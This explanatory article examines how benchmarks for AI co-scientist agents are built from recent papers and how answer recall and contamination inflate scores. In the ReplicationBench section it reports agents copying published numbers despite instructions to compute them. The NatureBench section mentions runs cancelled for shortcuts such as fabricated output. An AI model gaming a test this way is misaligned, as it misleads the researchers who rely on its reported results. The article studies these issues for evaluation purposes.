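# Building benchmarks for AI co-scientist agents from recently published papers

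## AI co-scientists and the problem of remembered answers

An AI co-scientist is a software agent, built around a language model, that plans analyses, runs code on research data and reports findings. Researchers evaluate these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers and a scoring rule. One way to build a task is to turn a finding from a recent journal article with publicly available data and code into a question, give the agent the data, and check whether it reaches the same finding. The article is called the source paper, and its finding is the reference answer used to score the agent's answer. Because the reference answer is already public and language models learn from public text, the model may have learned the answer during training.

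### From language model to co-scientist

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of writing, including scientific articles, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Once training ends, the numbers stop changing, and the model works from the text it is given and whatever training has left in those numbers. It can often reproduce facts from the articles, and sometimes whole sentences, even though it does not store copies of them.

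A language model on its own can explain how to analyse a file but cannot open one. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model writes down, such as running code or querying a database, and returns the results as text. *HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) describes this cycle as think, act, observe. The agent works out what the user wants and makes a plan, then acts, for example by writing code. The outcome, which may be a table or an error message, is added to the text the model reads before the next round, and the cycle repeats until the model settles on an answer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in its title only for systems that choose the next action themselves, without a human, within at least one stage of research. This excludes a chat in which a person directs every step.

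Biomni is an agent for biomedical research from Stanford. More than 10,000 laboratories use a prototype of it, according to Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026). It has access to 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. According to *Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the agent responds to a request by picking the tools that seem relevant and drafting a plan, then writes code for each step and revises the plan as results come in. In one trial, a researcher gave it 458 spreadsheet files of glucose and body-temperature readings from 30 people and asked whether they held any meaningful patterns of heat production. Biomni ran a ten-step analysis that inferred meals from spikes in glucose and compared body temperature before and after them. Stanford says the analysis took 40 minutes, and Jure Leskovec, the computer scientist who leads the work, estimates that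 a person would have needed 60 hours or more.

Alber, Chen and colleagues built CellVoyager only for single-cell data, so it is narrower than Biomni. It proposes analyses and carries them out in a computational notebook, a document that mixes code with its output. Its design is also more rigid. Separate language models plan, write code, handle feedback, interpret and summarise, always in that order, and the user sets the number of steps in advance.

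Single-cell RNA sequencing, the method behind CellVoyager's data, counts the RNA copies that each gene has produced in each cell, which shows which genes are active in which cells. The result is a large table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene, plus a second table with information about each cell, such as the donor, the donor's age and the treatment. *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery* describes a typical analysis, which begins by cleaning the data and compressing the thousands of gene columns into a few dimensions. The analyst then groups similar cells into clusters, names the cell type of each cluster and asks further questions, such as which genes differ in activity between two conditions. A co-scientist has to choose and order these steps itself.

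### Dataset, question, reference answer

Panigrahi and colleagues define a benchmark task as a triplet (D, Q, A), where D is a dataset from a real experiment with any auxiliary files, Q is a research question that takes several steps of analysis to answer, and A is the reference answer. The agent receives D and Q, and only the grader sees A. HeurekaBench is their general method for producing such triplets from published studies. They used it to make sc-HeurekaBench, a single-cell biology benchmark with 50 open-ended and 50 multiple-choice questions drawn from 13 papers.

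The answer, A, is the hard part of the triplet to produce. For a narrow computational question, such as how many genes pass a given statistical threshold, anyone can produce the answer by running the prescribed calculation. An open question of the kind a biologist would ask a colleague can't be answered that way, and a benchmark builder who wrote their own answer would need some reason to trust it.

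Specialists spent months or years on the data behind a published finding, and other specialists reviewed the claim before a journal accepted it. The claim refers to a particular dataset, so a benchmark can give an agent that dataset and ask a definite question about it. If the researchers released their code, the benchmark builder can run it to check whether it reproduces the published result, as Panigrahi and colleagues did for every finding before turning it into a question. Peer review does not make a finding true, and a second competent team might read the same data differently. Still, few, if any, other sources of open research questions seem to come with data, an answer and a way to check it.

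The publication that makes a finding usable as an answer key can also put it in a model's training data. The article goes online, often after an earlier draft, and press summaries and later reviews repeat its main result. Any of these texts can end up in the material used to train the next model. Requiring open data and code increases the risk, because papers that provide them tend to be free to read and are therefore the easiest to collect for training. An unpublished finding would be less likely to have leaked, but it would lack the review and public code that make a published one suitable as a key.

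### One question, four ways to answer it

In Panigrahi and colleagues' paper, the first example of an open-ended question from sc-HeurekaBench is "What changes in cytokine expression are observed in the aging muscle microenvironment?" Cytokines are small proteins that cells, especially immune cells, use to signal to one another. The microenvironment is everything around the muscle fibres, including blood vessels, connective tissue, nerves and immune cells. According to the reference answer, the gene IL6, which codes for the inflammatory cytokine interleukin-6, is more active in aged muscle in several vascular cell types (smooth muscle cells, pericytes and, as a trend, arterial endothelial cells) and in two connective-tissue cell types, tenocytes and fibroblasts. The answer also includes lower activity in aged fibroblasts of IGF1, a gene that codes for a growth factor that helps muscle repair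 itself.

The source paper, *Human skeletal muscle aging atlas* (Kedlian, Wang and colleagues, 2024), profiled 90,902 cells and 92,259 nuclei from the rib muscles of 17 organ donors, eight aged roughly 20 to 40 and nine aged roughly 60 to 75. It supplied 11 of the 50 open-ended questions, more than any other paper. An agent can reach the right answer to the cytokine question in four ways.

The test is meant to measure how well the agent analyses the data. The agent opens the table, finds the columns that record age and cell type, and corrects for the fact that some cells yield more RNA than others. Then it compares young with aged donors, one cell type at a time, for each gene that might matter. It also has to decide what counts as a change. Kedlian and colleagues required that more than 5 per cent of the cells expressed the gene and that a measure of statistical confidence, from 0 to 1,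 exceeded 0.9.

Careful analysis may produce an answer that is correct about the data but only partly matches the reference answer. The cytokine gene that stood out most in the human atlas was CCL2, whose product attracts immune cells. Its activity rose with age in several cell populations, and it appears in the paper's abstract. IL10, an anti-inflammatory gene, declined in immune cells. Neither gene is in the reference answer, which comes from a later part of the paper that combined the new data with earlier studies into a set of 346,296 human and mouse cells and looked for changes common to both species. An agent that examined the human muscle cells carefully could reasonably lead with CCL2. It could also leave out IGF1, since the question asks about cytokines and biologists usually class IGF-1 as a growth factor.

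If the article was in the model's training text, the words "aging muscle microenvironment" may be enough for the model to recall the result without opening the dataset. Recall, or memorisation, means giving an answer remembered from training instead of deriving it from the data. A recalled answer would match this key very well, because the reference answer follows a sentence of the paper almost word for word, including the bracketed lists of cell types and the remark about a trend in arterial endothelial cells. An agent working only from the data would have no particular reason to group the cells in just that way.

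A model that had never seen the atlas could still do well from general knowledge, because both halves of the answer match what biologists believed about ageing long before the atlas was published. *IGF-1, the Cross Road of the Nutritional, Inflammatory and Hormonal Pathways*, a 2013 review, cites laboratory work in which excess IL-6 lowered IGF-1, and a study of 526 people in which the two together predicted grip strength. In 2014, *The Neuromuscular Junction* described high IL-6 as a mark of ageing and chronic inflammation as a cause of reduced IGF-1 production. *The role and mechanisms of myokines in sarcopenia*, a 2025 review, also reports that blood levels of IL-6 are two to four times higher in people over 80 than in young adults, and that elderly muscle has markedly less IGF-1. Kedlian and colleagues cite an earlier report that IL-6 from fibroblasts inhibits IGF-1, so even the cell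 type in the second half of the answer had a precedent.

A correct answer of this sort, about a finding the model has not seen, is an informed guess, and such guesses are weakest on details. General knowledge is enough to guess that IL6 rises somewhere in old muscle, but not that pericytes and tenocytes are among the places. The atlas also found that CCL2 rises in people but not in mice. That would have been much harder to guess, so a question about it would have been a better test of whether the agent had looked at the data.

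Many AI co-scientists can search the web, so they may find the paper a benchmark question came from. Huang and colleagues describe Biomni using PubMed, the main index of biomedical articles, and Google for tasks that depend on gathering existing knowledge. In this case the paper would be quick to find. It is free to read, and one of its section headings, "The human skeletal muscle microenvironment in aging", nearly matches the wording of the question. A Wellcome Sanger Institute news item, *Human muscle map reveals how we try to fight effects of ageing*, gives the paper's full reference next to the address of the data. An agent might not search, though. Huang and colleagues report that on single-cell tasks Biomni mostly wrote and ran code and made little use of databases. But it could still search unless the tester has switched search off.

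Searching the literature and drawing on prior knowledge are good practice in real research. In a test, though, they can let an agent find or recall the conclusion it was supposed to work out. Its score is then a poor guide to how it would do on data that nobody has written about yet, which is where a laboratory would want a co-scientist's help.

An agent can also mix recall and analysis within a single run. Panigrahi and colleagues read through their agents' work and found cases in which an agent needed to test whether a biological pathway was active and had a proper tool for it, but instead averaged the activity of a few genes it associated with the pathway from training. The agent ran code with the data open, but the choice of genes that decided the result came from memory. On multiple-choice questions, some agents ruled out options based on known literature. HeurekaBench scores only the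 final answer, and it is hard to tell such runs from sound ones by that alone.

### Contamination and the training cutoff

Contamination is any route by which a test's questions, answers or source papers reach the model before or during the test. Recalling the muscle paper results from contamination before the test, and finding it through a search engine is contamination during the test. The informed guess involves no contamination, because the model knew enough biology to expect the result without any leaked text. A check for contamination would therefore find nothing, even though the score was inflated.

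Contamination before the test can apparently be prevented easily by using only source papers that appeared after the training cutoff of every model under test. The cutoff is the date when a model's training data end, so no model could recall answers from papers that appeared later. Benchmark builders can check this by comparing dates, without inspecting the training data, which developers seldom release.

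Panigrahi and colleagues drew their candidates from articles published in 2024 and 2025 to reduce the risk that models would answer from memory, and they claimed only that this choice "partially mitigates" the risk. Their caution was right, since the muscle atlas came out in April 2024 and the best-scoring model in their tests, released in 2025, may have seen it in training. Using only papers published after a model's release would close that gap. However, an agent with search could still find those papers online, and a rise in IL6 with age would be just as easy to guess.

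## From a published paper to a checked question

Using recent papers gives some protection against models recalling the answers, but a finding may still not follow from the released data, and a question about it may be answerable without any data. Panigrahi and colleagues check for both problems in HeurekaBench (ICLR 2026). Language models read the papers and write code and questions, while human reviewers run the code and decide what to keep. Of 220 candidate findings from 22 papers, 41 passed the check against the data.

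### Choosing the papers

The 22 papers all use single-cell RNA sequencing and appeared in Nature and Cell journals in 2024 and 2025, including specialised titles such as *Nature Aging* and *Cell Stem Cell*. Each had to have its original analysis code in a public online repository and open data, either from CellxGene, a public platform for single-cell datasets, or from the paper's own resources. Panigrahi and colleagues write that recency only "partially mitigates" the risk of recall. Nine of the 13 papers that supplied questions date from 2024, the older of the two years, and they account for 37 of the 50 open-ended questions and 36 of the 50 multiple-choice ones.

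The code requirement is the main difference from BaisBench, the benchmark that *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery* introduced. According to Panigrahi and colleagues, BaisBench has a single language model write multiple-choice questions from the article, and nobody checks them against the data or the code. Such a question can look sensible even when the dataset cannot answer it, for instance because the result came from staining tissue and examining it under a microscope. An agent that analysed the data properly would be marked wrong.

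### Extracting candidate findings

Four modules do the automated work before people step in. Each is a commercial language model with a fixed set of written instructions, called a prompt.

InsightExtractor, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, takes an article and returns ten findings, which HeurekaBench calls insights, ranked by importance. Each has a summary of one to three sentences, an explanation of how the authors reached the finding, including methods and statistics, and up to 15 supporting sentences copied from the article as closely as possible. Panigrahi and colleagues call these sentences the grounding text. Reviewers later compare their results with this text, and the model that writes the questions also uses it. That probably explains why the reference answer about cytokines in ageing muscle follows a sentence of the muscle atlas so closely.

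The prompt instructs the model to draw on the abstract first, then the results, the figures and their legends, the discussion and finally the methods. It also instructs the model to prefer unexpected or counterintuitive results and to exclude general background. These preferences partly conflict. Counterintuitive results suit a benchmark because they are hard to guess, but the abstract holds the most widely repeated claims, which a model being tested is more likely to remember than a detail deep in the results.

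Panigrahi and colleagues tested whether InsightExtractor picks out the findings an expert would. They collected papers paired with a finding already written by a specialist, 50 from FlyBase, a database of fruit-fly genes, and 21 from BixBench, another benchmark for computational biology. GPT-4o then judged how closely the extracted findings matched the expert's. For FlyBase, it rated 44 as strongly related, two as weakly related and four as unrelated. For BixBench, the counts were 14, four and three.

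The test was lenient because one strong match in the list was enough. It shows that the extracted findings usually include the expert's, but not how good the other findings are. GPT-4o also wrote the list it was judging.

### Matching findings to code

The next task is to find the scripts behind each finding. Eighteen of the 22 repositories had fewer than 100 code files, but the largest among the papers that supplied questions had about 215. CodeDescriber describes each file in a paragraph that covers its main functions, scientific purpose and details such as file formats. Like the remaining two modules, it runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. CodeMatcher then takes one finding and all the descriptions, and returns the names of up to five relevant files. It works from the descriptions alone, so a mistake in a description carries over into the match.

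CodeGenerator receives the finding and the full contents of the chosen files, and writes a new Python program. The program is divided into steps, each with an explanation and a list of the files it is based on. The prompt forbids any data preparation that is not in the original and requires figures in the original order and style, which lets a reviewer compare them with the published ones.

The reviewers therefore run a translation of the authors' code. This avoids some of the problems with research scripts, which may use another language, such as R, or depend on folders that exist only on the authors' computers. But CodeGenerator is given the finding it has to reproduce, so it could choose thresholds or groupings that favour the expected pattern. The human reviewers are the only safeguard against this.

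Panigrahi and colleagues tested the description and matching modules on InsightBench, a business analytics benchmark in which experts had paired each finding with the steps of its analysis. They turned each analysis step into a separate file and pooled 215 files from 50 findings to match the size of the largest real repository. The modules assigned 158 of the 215 files correctly and retrieved, on average, 74.6 per cent of the files a finding needed.

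Panigrahi and colleagues consider this setting challenging because of the number of files. It was easy in another way, since every file held exactly one step of one analysis. In a real repository, one script may produce several figures, and scripts may depend on one another. Even at the measured rate, CodeGenerator would often lack one of the files it needs. CodeGenerator was not tested separately, and its output goes straight to the reviewers.

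### Running the code, and why most findings failed

The reviewers always made three small edits before running a program. They added lines to load the dataset, because CodeGenerator writes code for a dataset already in memory. They translated gene identifiers, since datasets often label genes with Ensembl codes while papers use names such as IL6. And they changed variable and column names to match the actual data. They could also supply extra files if a program needed them.

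Once a program ran, the reviewers compared its figures and statistics with the grounding text and the article. If they matched, the result became a validated finding, meaning one that someone has reproduced by running code on the paper's data. Panigrahi and colleagues give no numerical tolerance for a match, so the reviewers had to use their judgement. Of the 220 candidates, 41 (19 per cent) passed, and these came from 13 of the 22 papers.

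Some candidates failed because the reviewers did not have the right data. One kind of workflow needed bulk RNA sequencing, which measures average gene activity across a whole tissue sample, but CellxGene held only single-cell data. Running the program on the single-cell data gave results that differed from the paper's. In other cases the right dataset lacked necessary labels. For example, a paper might have based its finding on finer groups within a cell type, but the public table had no column for them.

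Incomplete labels are a familiar problem in this field. *Persistent hindrances to data re-use in single-cell genomics* describes how the team behind Gemma, a database of re-analysed gene-expression studies, tried to reuse public single-cell datasets. The team had to check whether each dataset's depositors had included cell types and the counts for each cell.

A few candidates were too general to test. One was only the claim that the muscle atlas is comprehensive and a valuable resource for research on ageing.

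Some other findings depend on specialised tools such as SCENIC, which infers which genes regulate which others, or CellPhoneDB and CellChat, which infer how cells signal to one another. CodeGenerator hallucinated the use of these tools or their output, so the reviewers could not validate the findings. Panigrahi and colleagues reused some of this material in sc-HeurekaBench-TU, a separate set of 12 open-ended questions that tests whether an agent can work with such tools. They took the questions only from papers with at least one validated finding, but the reference answers are still supported only by the papers themselves.

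A rejected finding may still be true. Panigrahi and colleagues expect that many of the rejected findings would pass with the correct inputs, and the reasons they list for rejection mostly concern missing data and the limits of CodeGenerator. But the rejections affect what the benchmark tests. A finding passes if five or fewer scripts can establish it, the public dataset has all the labels, and common software is enough, so findings that took the most elaborate analysis are the most likely to be rejected.

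### Writing and filtering the questions

For each validated finding, a language model writes two open-ended and two multiple-choice questions with answers. The 41 findings yield 82 questions of each type. The prompt describes the task as writing assignments for PhD students who will have the dataset but not the article. A question may not prescribe a method, combine two questions, or merely rephrase the summary of the finding. Its answer should also be more than "increase" or "decrease".

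One of the resulting questions asks how the proportions of different tumour-cell states change after chemotherapy in neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of nerve tissue. According to the reference answer, two states became rarer and three became more common. The answer also includes a further cell type that made up less than 10 per cent of tumour cells in most samples, while some samples had far more of it and changed significantly after treatment. An agent that answered the question as asked could easily leave out this last part, which gives no direction of change.

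The model did not always follow the intent of its instructions. One open-ended question asks which genes define a "novel" cell population "identified in the study". The dataset alone does not show which population the authors considered new, so the question favors models that can recall the article.

For multiple-choice questions, the wrong options are supposed to reflect mistakes that a competent analyst might make. One question asks which of four groups of macrophages, a type of immune cell, shrinks after therapy. Some questions have more than one correct option. Reviewers checked the finding behind the correct answer, but nobody ran code to show that the other options were false. Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that some options marked as wrong may be scientifically plausible.

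Panigrahi and colleagues then filtered all the questions automatically with a no-data control. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each answered every question without data or tools, to show what a model already knows or can guess. The team discarded a multiple-choice question if both models got it right. For open-ended questions, they had a language model (an LLM judge) grade each answer against the reference answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and discarded the question if both answers scored above 3.0.

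This rule is fairly permissive, because a question stays in the benchmark even if one of the two models answers it perfectly from memory, as long as the other does not. The threshold for open-ended questions may be even weaker. In the benchmark's final scoring, the judge gives full credit for a fact only if the answer backs it with numbers or labels from the dataset. If the filter used the same rubric, a model without the data could hardly score above 3, however much it remembered.

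The filter also depends on what two particular models could answer in 2025, and GPT-5 later answered about a third of the surviving multiple-choice questions without the data.

The reviewers then filtered the questions by hand, removing duplicates and any question containing claims that did not appear in the record of the finding. They also removed questions about parts of a finding that the code had not confirmed. For example, a paper might support one half of a claim with RNA counts and the other half with immunofluorescence, which makes chosen proteins glow under a microscope. No analysis of the RNA data can reproduce the microscope result, so the reviewers would remove a question about it.

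After both filters, 50 questions of each type remained out of 82. Four papers supplied 30 of the 50 open-ended questions: the muscle atlas, the neuroblastoma study, an atlas of the ageing mouse ovary, and a study of infections in the placenta. Questions from one paper share a dataset, so an agent can lose several marks through a single mistake, such as misreading the donor age column. The 50 questions therefore provide less information than 50 independent ones would.

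### What a successful rerun proves

Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, use a distinction between three kinds of reproducibility. Methods reproducibility means a study gives enough detail for others to repeat its procedures exactly. Results reproducibility means others obtain the same results when they follow the procedures as closely as they can. Inferential reproducibility means others reach the same scientific conclusion, either by reanalysing the data or by running a new study. The HeurekaBench check establishes results reproducibility, because its programs are new but apply the original paper's logic to the original data.

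For a benchmark, this is the most useful of the three because it shows at least one way to get from the dataset to the reference answer, so the question is answerable. It also catches some errors in the published record. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues) lists coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping as reasons a reanalysis may not reproduce the published numbers. A check like HeurekaBench's would expose a wrongly copied number, but it might miss a coding mistake, since CodeGenerator takes its logic from the source paper's scripts and could repeat the mistake.

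Rerunning the code cannot show that a finding is biologically true. The muscle atlas uses data from 17 donors. If the nine older donors happened to have more inflamed muscles than most people their age, the code would still produce the same rise in IL6. Detecting the problem would require data from new donors.

Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiological study that was published with a computational notebook. Other researchers used the notebook to reproduce the calculations, which ultimately led to the study's retraction.

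An error of this kind does limited harm when a question asks only what a particular dataset shows. It does more harm when an agent analyses the data better than the authors did. Suppose the laboratory had processed the young and old samples on different days, and the authors had mistaken part of the resulting difference for an effect of age. An agent that corrected for this would disagree with the reference answer and score lower than one that repeated the error. The HeurekaBench check would not catch the error, because the reviewers ask whether the published analysis gives the published result.

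### How often code exists, and how often it runs

Requiring open code and data sharply reduces the number of usable papers, so the benefit has to justify the loss. The best evidence comes from Miske and colleagues, who sampled 600 social-science papers from 2009 to 2018. They obtained the data, or the sources needed to rebuild them, for 183 papers and assessed 145 of those. They counted a paper as precisely reproduced if all its statistics came out the same, and as approximately reproduced if results differed by no more than 15 per cent, or p-values by no more than 0.05.

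| What the analysts had | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| The authors' data, no code | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Original sources only, from which they rebuilt the dataset | 11.0% | 38.1% |

Careful researchers may be more likely to share their code, which would account for some of the difference. But written descriptions of an analysis also leave out many small decisions that code records. In biomedicine, *ClaroAI-Bench*, a 2026 test of whether AI agents can reproduce published results, reports a similar pattern, with papers that had accessible data and code scoring 2.9 times higher for reproduction than papers with restricted access.

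Only a minority of papers share both data and code. Miske and colleagues obtained both for 122 of their 600 papers, or 20.3 per cent. Sharma, Ayyala and colleagues (*Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research*, 2024) examined 453 papers published between 2016 and 2021 in eight leading genomics and bioinformatics journals. About half shared their analysis code. Among the 204 papers that generated new data, 29.9 per cent shared both code and data, and another 39.7 per cent shared only data.

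The most selective general journals do not do much better. *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025) reports an automated text analysis of all 2,680 research papers that *Science* published from 2021 to 2024. Of the papers that had generated code, 41 per cent shared it, compared with 29 per cent for Public Library of Science (PLOS) journals and 8 per cent for Taylor and Francis journals. *Science* already required its authors to make all data and code available, with exceptions for reasons such as privacy.

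Code-sharing rates vary widely by field and institution. *The rise of open data practices among bioscientists* covers 555 University of Edinburgh papers from 2014 to 2023. Of the 191 that used code, 112 shared it. *Code sharing in ecology and evolution increases citation rates but remains uncommon* reports that only 55 of 1,001 papers made R code available.

A statement that data or code is available is not always reliable either. *An assessment of data and code sharing in research* covers American-funded work on the biology of ageing from 2017 to 2022. When an article stated that its code was available, the reviewers could confirm this in 81 per cent of cases. The figure for data was 63 per cent. One article relied on code from a website whose domain had since expired and now led to lewd advertising.

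Code that a benchmark builder can download may still fail to run. In the largest test in biomedicine, Samuel and Mietchen collected 27,271 Jupyter notebooks from repositories linked to 3,467 publications and tried to rerun the Python ones automatically. They could install all the required software for 10,388 of the 15,817 notebooks that listed it. Of those 10,388, only 1,203 ran without an error and 879 (8.5 per cent) gave results identical to the originals.

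Automatic reruns are a harsh test because nobody repairs the code. Changing a file path or installing an older version of a library would have fixed some of those notebooks. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* tried simple repairs on R files from more than 2,000 studies in the Harvard Dataverse, an online research archive. According to *OpenSAFELY*, which summarises the results, 74 per cent of the files stopped with an error when rerun, and 56 per cent still did after the researchers removed fixed file paths and loaded the missing libraries.

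Code that runs to the end may also produce the wrong numbers. Of 100 code packages in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026), 40 ran completely, and 14 of those 40 gave results that matched the published ones. Another 12 gave different results, and missing instructions or unclear output made it impossible to tell for 12 more. This is why HeurekaBench's reviewers had to compare the output with the article, not just check that the program finished without errors.

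These rates help interpret HeurekaBench's yield of 41 out of 220, though they are not directly comparable. The benchmark's builders could drop any finding that gave trouble, and they used new programs written for the public dataset. Miske and colleagues reproduced far more, with people adapting the original authors' code where necessary. This suggests that a good part of what HeurekaBench lost was reproducible, and that more hours of expert work would have recovered some of it.

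Agents may eventually put in those hours. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, the coding agent Claude Code reproduced 20 of 33 computational papers after finding the data, obtaining the code and rebuilding the software environment by itself. Panigrahi and colleagues also propose using agents for part of the validation. But a benchmark validated by agents would contain mainly findings that agents can already reproduce, so it would probably be easier than one validated by people.

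### Which papers get through

Most papers fail at least one requirement, so a benchmark of this kind is not a representative sample of research. When Miske and colleagues measured this bias in their own field, political science and economics made up 31 per cent of the 600 papers they started with but 51 per cent of those they could test, because researchers in those disciplines share data more often. The number of education papers fell from 69 to nine.

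In genomics, the filter appears to favour work on existing data. Sharma and colleagues found that 61.7 per cent of papers that reanalysed public data shared their code, compared with 36.3 per cent of papers that produced their own data. HeurekaBench also leans towards atlases, which are large reference collections that researchers build for others to use and therefore tend to label carefully. Five of its 13 papers have "atlas" in the title, and they supply 31 of the 50 open-ended questions. A typical laboratory dataset comes from a small experiment, has patchy labels and is much less likely to pass the filter, so an agent's benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well it would handle such data.

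Open papers may also be better known. *Code sharing in ecology and evolution increases citation rates but remains uncommon* links shared code to more citations. That adds to the risk of recall, since a model has more chances to learn a result that more papers repeat.

Preferring recent papers also helps because researchers have become more willing to share. Miske and colleagues found a modest rise in the availability of data and code over the ten years they covered. Journals are also tightening their rules. In *Formalizing our commitment to code sharing*, Pariente and Cadwallader (2026) announced that *PLOS Biology* would require code sharing, which it had previously only requested routinely. Benchmark builders should therefore find more candidates, though perhaps fewer than the rule implies. Five of the eight journals that Sharma and colleagues examined had mandatory code policies, yet about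 half of the papers in the sample came without code.

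## What agents are asked to do with a paper's result

HeurekaBench gives an agent a dataset and a question and withholds the rest of the source paper. Other benchmarks also start from published results with open data, but some provide nearly the whole article and others only a folder of raw data. How much they provide affects how much a model's memory of the paper can help. A model trained on text about a paper is more likely to retain the direction of its main effect than a number to four digits, so a benchmark that scores the direction is easier to pass by recall.

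CORE-Bench gives the agent a paper's complete code and requires it to reproduce the results, which tests whether the agent can get someone else's software to run. The designs below give the agent progressively less to work with.

### The full text with its numbers masked

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results without its code. It divides 20 peer-reviewed astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the original paper. The agent receives the dataset, instructions and the paper's text without its figures, and has to write software that produces the published numbers. Astrophysics suits this design because its researchers work mostly on computers with archived data. To limit the computing needed, Ye and colleagues required that a paper's core results take less than six hours on an ordinary workstation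 with one graphics processor.

In one of the easiest tasks, the agent counts the stars in a catalogue from the Gaia satellite that meet four conditions, and the reference answer is 864,268. In one of the hardest, it implements a method for calculating gravitational forces between simulated particles and measures the method's error, which would take a human expert several weeks. The paper's authors set a tolerance for each number to allow for effects such as random sampling. A task counts as correct only if every number falls within its tolerance, so grading needs no LLM judge.

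A paper contains its own results, so Ye and colleagues had to hide them. A language model copied each manuscript in paragraph-sized pieces and replaced any value that would reveal an answer with a placeholder. They then had a model search the masked text for missed values. The whole process cost less than five dollars per paper.

Ye and colleagues ran seven models once each on the unmasked manuscripts to find out whether masking mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19 to 46 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini gained between seven and nine points, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly lower. Ye and colleagues write that some agents gained 15 to 20 points or more, but in their table of scores only Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained that much.

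The instructions had forbidden copying and required the agent to compute every result from the data, or return an empty answer if it could not. Agents that copied had often failed at the calculation several times first. An agent that copies a printed number after being told not to will probably use a remembered one too, so a benchmark that relies on telling agents to ignore what they know may not work.

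Masking cannot remove what a model learned in training. A masked manuscript may even help a model remember the result, because it names the topic, dataset and method, and often leaves the rest of the sentence that contained the number. Fifteen of the 20 papers date from 2018 to 2024, early enough that most of the models could have seen them in training. Ye and colleagues therefore ran a no-data control, which they call a no-computation baseline. They removed the tools for running code and required each model to submit its best guess for every task. The share of correct guesses ranged from 1.8 per cent for GPT-5 to 8.3 per cent for o3.

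Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern in their set-up, though they add that these rates are not a strict upper limit. The rates are less reassuring when compared with the agents' scores. The best agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22 per cent, and it guessed about 5 per cent correctly without computing anything. For o3 the figures were 16 and 8 per cent, so forced guesses alone would have earned about half its score. o3 may not have guessed that often in the real runs, where it was told not to guess, but the guess rates are high enough to matter when comparing two weak agents. The control also cannot distinguish recall from informed guesses.

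Exact numbers are probably the main reason the guessing rates are so low. The drawback of this design is that the text describes the method, so the agent never has to choose one. The benchmark therefore mainly measures whether an agent can follow a description correctly and keep working. Many could not, including o3 and o4-mini, which tended to stop early, with median runs of five and two minutes, compared with 40 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

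An extension called ReplicationBench-Plus makes suitable papers easier to find by using only those built with ShowYourWork, a framework that regenerates a paper's results from its data each time the manuscript compiles. A language model drafted 58 tasks from 11 such papers, and experts reviewed the drafts. Papers published this way would spare a benchmark builder much of the work HeurekaBench's reviewers did to rerun analyses. The seven models scored between 12 and 25 per cent on these tasks.

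### The problem without the method

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) withholds the paper's method and has the agent find its own. Each source paper reports the best score so far on a measurable scientific problem, such as classifying cells or predicting the properties of molecules. The agent receives the data, a description of the problem and the measure of success, and has four hours to build a method that does as well as the published one on hidden test cases.

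The builders produced the tasks with a pipeline called NatureGym, in which language-model agents carry out each stage and people confirm the important corrections. It began with about 5,500 items from ten Nature-family journals, published from 2022 to 2025. Removing news, reviews and other items that were not research left about 2,500 articles, and the pipeline then applied three tests:

- The paper's core contribution had to be a problem that machine learning can address.
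- The paper had to claim the best result on a measure of quality that a program can score without human judgement.
- The data had to be complete, public, downloadable without an application and no larger than 50 gigabytes.

About 200 papers passed. Checking the downloaded data reduced them to about 180, and building the task packages to about 160. Trial runs then exposed faults such as leaked answers and distorted problem descriptions. In some runs, the agent also received the source paper and had to reproduce its method, to test whether the package contained what the method needed. After reviewing the runs, the builders dropped 45 tasks. The remaining 90 represent fewer than 4 per cent of the research articles.

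The builders hide the published method from the agent with what they call an information firewall. They keep a file from the paper's release only if someone would need it whatever method they used. This leaves the raw inputs and removes anything specific to the published method, including its data preparation and its intermediate and final outputs. The remaining files may not identify the source paper, and the agent cannot search the web. The scoring program and the test answers sit on a separate service, which the agent can query any number of times during its four hours. Each query returns the agent's score and its distance from the published one.

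Because the tasks use 81 different main measures, the builders convert each result to a relative gap:

g = d × (m − s) / |s|

Here m is the agent's score, s is the published score, and d is +1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower ones are. If the published accuracy is 0.80 and the agent reaches 0.90, g is 0.125. An agent matches the paper if its average g over the task's test sets is at least 0, and surpasses it if the average is above 0.1.

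On some problems, no agent can reach the threshold for surpassing the paper. If a measure cannot exceed 1 and the published score is 0.92, even a perfect result gives a g of less than 0.09. A low rate of surpassing papers therefore partly reflects how good the published results were.

Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first among twelve models, matching or beating the published result on 47.8 per cent of the tasks and beating it on 17.8 per cent. The corresponding figures for the weakest model, MiniMax-M2.7, were 13.3 and 1.1 per cent. An LLM judge checked each run for shortcuts such as fabricated output and cancelled the scores of the runs it flagged, including 13 by GPT-5.5. The most common way agents matched a paper was by turning the scientific problem into a standard prediction task, which they did in 45.5 per cent of successes.

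Knowing the paper's conclusion can help with a question about a finding, but it is useless here because the agent has to produce predictions for hidden cases. Remembering the method could help, as could remembering a later and better method for the same public dataset. The firewall does not prevent this, since a model may recognise the problem from a description of the data. Papers from 2022 to 2024 supplied 56 of the 90 tasks. According to *NatureBench*, its builders chose the publication window partly with contamination in mind, but they also wanted enough papers and reasonably current software.

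In their discussion of validity, the builders cover extreme scores, tasks that use only part of a paper, leaks in the data and attempts to exploit the scoring service. They include no test of memorisation, such as comparing older papers with newer ones or asking the models whether they could name the source paper or its method.

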